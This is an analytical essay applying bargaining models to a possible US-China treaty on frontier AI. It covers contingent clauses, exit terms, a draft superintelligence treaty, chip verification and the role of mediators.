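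A clause that gave the leader a share s and the other side the rest would make the treaty worth 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) to each side. That exceeds 0.675, the value of waiting, only if s is above 0.85, so a milder clause would not work here. Governments that dislike risk are easier to satisfy. If a share were worth its square root to them, each would value an even split at about 0.71 and waiting still at 0.675, so they could sign an even split on the first day.

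*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies the best instructions that two parties could give to a joint agent, such as a robot or a corporation. In its example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. An even split gives each 20, but if the agent instead gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the color correctly, each expects 27.

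Critch and Russell proved that when priors differ, the best terms shift weight over time toward the interests of the party whose prior better predicted what the agent has observed. Suppose A and B begin with equal weights, and each gives itself a 75% chance of leading in any year. If A leads in the first year, the weights become 3 to 1 in A's favor, because A gave that result a 75% probability and B gave it 25%. If A leads again, they become 9 to 1.

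### What the bet requires

In *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, Yildiz (2002) modeled two parties whose assets will pay uncertain amounts on a fixed date. They may disagree about the amounts, and news arrives while they bargain. They do not discount the future, so all they lose by delaying is the chance to bet or to insure each other before the news is out. Yildiz proved that if they can write contracts on every event that affects the payments or that they disagree about, agreement on the first day is always an equilibrium, and any other equilibrium gives them the same payoffs. He concluded that optimism caused delay in other models, including his own, because those models did not allow side bets.

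In one of his examples, each party is certain that tomorrow's news will show that its own asset is the safe one. If they can only trade fixed shares of the assets for fixed payments, they wait for the news and expect payoffs of 4 and about 4.24. If they could agree that whoever is right gets both assets, each would expect 4.5 and they would sign today.

Some of the conditions behind this result are hard to meet in a treaty. For example, offers must expire before the next news arrives. If an offer stays open, the other side can wait and accept it only if the news makes the terms favorable, and a party that foresees this offers nothing. Governments often take months or years to ratify a treaty after signing it, so each could see how the AI race develops before deciding whether to be bound. A contingent clause would therefore need to take effect quickly.

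Yildiz also assumed that neither party has private information. If A is confident because of a secret training run, B should wonder why A is so eager to bet. Critch and Russell assumed common knowledge of priors and called the assumption "critical", since parties who hear each other's views should first revise their own. The simple example of A and B works with a weaker assumption than common knowledge of priors, but only because neither side treats the other's willingness to sign as evidence.

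Yildiz needed further conditions to show that delay cannot occur, and not just that immediate agreement is possible. One is that the parties agree on how likely each is to be the one making each offer, which is what the optimists in his other models disagree about.

### Measuring the lead and keeping the loser in

A clause that depends on who leads the AI race can work only if both governments can tell who leads. The term "the leading state" is not clear enough, because some of the available measures compare users' preferences and others estimate a gap in months. A treaty could name one test, but both governments would then prepare for that test. A clause that gave the leader at least 85% of the benefits would also add a reason to race, although the treaty is meant to slow the race down.

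The two governments might more safely bet on an event further from the AI frontier. American officials expect chip controls to keep China behind, while Chinese researchers expect the controls to speed up domestic production. The governments could tie some benefits to the share of AI chips in China that Chinese companies make in 2029. Inspectors could check that figure, though each government could also influence it.

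The loser must also keep complying after the result is known. This problem doesn't arise in Critch and Russell's model, where the agent carries out its instructions whoever turns out to be right, but a state can leave an agreement. By Fearon's enforcement formula, if cheating yields 5 a year and a state's yearly share is 0.5, the deal holds as long as cheating is detected within two years. If the state's share falls to 0.15, cheating must be detected within about fifteen months. The two sides could raise the penalty for default by leaving money or chips in a third country as a deposit. They could also bet only a small part of the benefits, but in the example above that would not persuade them to sign.

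### Exit and review clauses

A short treaty postpones part of the disagreement. Suppose the surplus arrives in yearly instalments with a total present value of 1, and the first is worth 0.1. If A and B split the first instalment equally and let next year's leader take the rest, each expects 0.05 from the first year and 0.675 from the rest, or 0.725 in total, which is again more than waiting is worth. This assumes that a year of cooperation does not change who will lead. That is doubtful if the treaty limits training, because the side that is behind could use the year to catch up.

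*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such limits should end. It assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training, and that the main harm to a party that breaks the agreement is a loss of reputation. Finke surveyed eight earlier agreements or groups of agreements, and none states which conditions would show that its purpose had been achieved. They mostly deal with a party that wants to leave early.

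Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The notice period is short because a rival outside the treaty might build a frontier data centre, and members would need time to respond. The fastest construction of such a centre so far took about four months. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it similarly cited threats from terrorists and "rogue" states rather than a Russian violation.

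A treaty can also include a contingent clause that raises the cap when safety improves, rather than one that depends on who leads the race. Suppose one government is 80% sure that researchers will learn to make advanced AI safe within three years, and another thinks the chance is 20%. Both could sign a treaty that lifts the limits once AI systems pass an agreed safety test, because the first expects a short pause and the second expects protection for as long as it is needed. Unlike a clause based on who is ahead, which encourages racing, this one gives both governments a reason to fund safety research.

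It is hard to choose a test for lifting the limits. Finke rated a fixed time limit high for verifiability but low for accuracy, meaning how well it tracks whether the risks have fallen. Progress in safety and preparedness scored high for accuracy but only medium for verifiability. Companies would have a strong interest in passing the test without solving the underlying problem. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

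A fixed term also creates a deadline, and optimism causes delay before deadlines. If the treaty lapses unless the parties agree, a government that expects to lead can end the limits by refusing every proposal. The expiry date may make this worse. Simsek and Yildiz found that in political negotiations a party's current power matters most just after an election and less as the next one approaches. A five-year treaty that took effect in mid-2027 would expire a few months before the American presidential election of 2032, when their model predicts gridlock. Four-year terms that began soon after an American inauguration would avoid this.

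### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft would make the United States and China the first members of the treaty's governing council, each with a veto.

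- Countries would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Within 120 days, countries would bring every group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities.
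- Countries would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The draft does not say what either government would gain by refusing, but its terms suggest some likely hopes.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What it would give up | Its lead in AI and the income its companies expect from stronger models | Its chance to overtake, and control over who enters its data centres |
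| What it would get | A verified halt to Chinese progress | A verified halt to American progress, and easier access to chips for monitored sites |
| What it might hope to gain by waiting | A larger lead, and terms that reflect it | A domestic chip industry, and less need for American consent |

The rules on chips show why the last row matters. Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but buying the machines that make chips would require the agreement of every council member. The United States could therefore use its veto to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers. A Chinese government that expects to build its own machines in a few years would have a good reason to sign later, if at all. An American government that expects to pull further ahead would have a reason to reject equal vetoes, since its vote would carry no more weight even if its forecast came true.

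A state that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other members could still act against it, including with military force. These terms make each side's promise more believable than Finke's four months' notice would, because no state could use the treaty to prepare for a sprint to superintelligence. But a government that can't easily leave has more reason to hold out for better terms before it signs, as Fearon's work on long-lasting agreements implies. The draft's reviews every three years do little to help, since any change would need the consent of both the United States and China.

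Scher and colleagues rely mainly on a shared belief in the danger. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, a treaty at 40 and losing at 0, and that a catastrophe would cost it 400. If it is 75% sure of winning and sees no danger, it values the race at 75 and refuses the treaty. If it sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, the race is worth only 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 400, or 27.5, so it signs. A chance of about 7% would be enough to make it sign. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is winning and still reach an agreement, but both would have to take the danger seriously. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither was concerned enough.

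They also argue that waiting makes a treaty harder to enforce. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, inspectors would have to track groups of about two chips instead of 16 to provide the same protection. To justify waiting, the expected gains would have to exceed this loss, but a government that doubts the danger may not count it as a loss.

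### Verification and joint tests

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways to check where AI chips are, what they are doing and whether a model submitted for testing is the real one.

Inspectors could locate chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. In the future, they might also locate chips by measuring how quickly each chip answers signals from servers around the world, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answer. Inspectors could check that a data centre is not training a large model by comparing its records with the number of chip-hours available and rerunning some of the work. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and slow external ones could still answer users' questions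 but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

Most of these methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart hope that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, but the Soviet government refused access in the test ban talks. The draft treaty that Scher later co-wrote might not fully solve this problem. It allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites per country each year, but each inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so either founding member could apparently block one on its own territory.

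Verification would also change what each side knows about the race. The draft requires countries to update their lists of chips every 90 days. These lists should bring A's and B's forecasts closer together if they disagree because each has information the other lacks, but may have no effect if they disagree about whether chips or engineers matter more. The students in the mock lawsuit had read the same file and still made very different predictions.

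Joint capability tests would provide more direct evidence. In the draft, an international body would test models to decide whether the limits need changing, and might give governments only a summary of the results. Negotiators who wanted to learn about each other's expectations could have each government seal a prediction before a test of its own model's score, its rival's score and the scores its rival would predict. When they opened the predictions, they would find out whether they had misjudged the models or each other. Even if they still disagreed about the future, they would know by how much, and Yildiz's immediate agreement theorem requires the parties to know each other's beliefs but not to share them.

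Either government could hide its strength by submitting a weak model for testing or withholding its best one. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that would run only code both sides had approved and could show that the tested model is the one a company uses. The hardware could not rule out a better model kept elsewhere. They also warn that researchers do not yet know how to test for many important properties of AI systems.

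### When a coming test delays a treaty

The learning models suggest that a planned test could delay agreement, because each side expects the new evidence to persuade the other. Suppose a joint test is due in a year, after which the winner would get 0.8 of the surplus and the loser 0.2. If each side is 75% sure of winning, each expects 0.65, which is worth 0.585 today if a year's delay reduces its value by 10%. To settle now, the two sides would together need 1.17 out of a surplus of 1, so they wait for the test.

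The two sides could avoid the delay by signing first and letting the test decide the shares. Both would prefer this to waiting, because each would expect 0.65 without the year's delay. This works only if they sign before the test, because a side that knows it has lost will not accept terms it would have accepted as a gamble. Yildiz's risky assets similarly lose their value for insurance once the news is known.

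Like other contingent clauses, this solution depends on the loser complying. Governments that do not trust each other to comply could hold the test immediately, before the prospect of it delays negotiations. Many small tests might also be better than one large one, because Yildiz found that the sides agree at once if they expect to learn slowly enough.

### Deadlines, partial agreements and mediators

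Negotiators often respond to a deadlock by setting a deadline, settling the easier issues or bringing in a mediator. Whether these methods help depends on why the sides are waiting. The table shows what the models imply about each method, although most of the models do not include partial agreements or mediators.

| Reason for delay | Firm deadline | Partial agreement | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
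| Open optimism | The sides wait for it | Works for issues that the lead does not affect | Helps mainly by suggesting contingent clauses |
| Expected learning | The sides may settle earlier, once learning slows | Shared data may bring the settlement forward or give the sides more to wait for | Can arrange early tests |
| Pretended stubbornness | Many deals come just before it | May lengthen the deadlock by making it cheaper | Can suggest a compromise without exposing either side |
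| Fear of raising the other side's hopes | Delay can occur even when both know the last date | Can cause delay if a concession looks like weakness | Can make the generous offer instead |
| Misjudging what the other will accept | May force offers that reveal the mistake | Gives each side some evidence about the other | Can compare the sides' limits in private |

In a model of pretrial bargaining by Vasserman and Yildiz, optimistic parties tend to settle either early or close to the deadline, as real litigants do. If treaty talks follow this pattern, governments that don't agree early may keep negotiating until the deadline, so setting an earlier one would save time.

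But negotiators may be waiting for the closing date. A conference host could make that date uncertain by drawing it by lot. In Yildiz's *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, an uncertain deadline can remove the delay if conditions change often enough. The method would probably do little for AI talks, because the balance of power between two countries does not change from day to day.

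The staged plan that Scher and colleagues attached to their draft is based on partial agreements. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Next they would set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits on training only in the third stage. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 fits the second stage.

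Under open optimism, it makes sense to start with small agreements and leave limits for later, because a government can accept a hotline whatever it expects from the race. In a war of attrition, small agreements could delay the large one. In Fearon's example of a two-year expected wait, each state loses 0.1 a year while there is no agreement. If a partial deal removed that loss, the expected wait would rise to two and a half years. Promising limits for a later stage could also lead both countries to build more data centres first, similar to how regions behave before late climate talks in Beccherle and Tirole's model.

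A mediator has little to add if both sides know each other's forecasts and can write any contract. If they misjudge each other, a mediator could ask each side for the worst terms it would accept and announce only whether any deal would satisfy both. Each side would be tempted to overstate what it needs, so the mediator might report that no deal exists when one does.

Mediators seem more useful when the sides are afraid to make an offer. In Abreu and Gul's model, a government that proposes a compromise reveals that it is flexible, and in Friedenberg's, a generous offer can make the other side hope for more. A third government can avoid both problems by proposing the compromise itself, collecting each side's reply in secret, and announcing the replies only if both accept. The United States and China would still have to find a mediator they both trusted with their replies.
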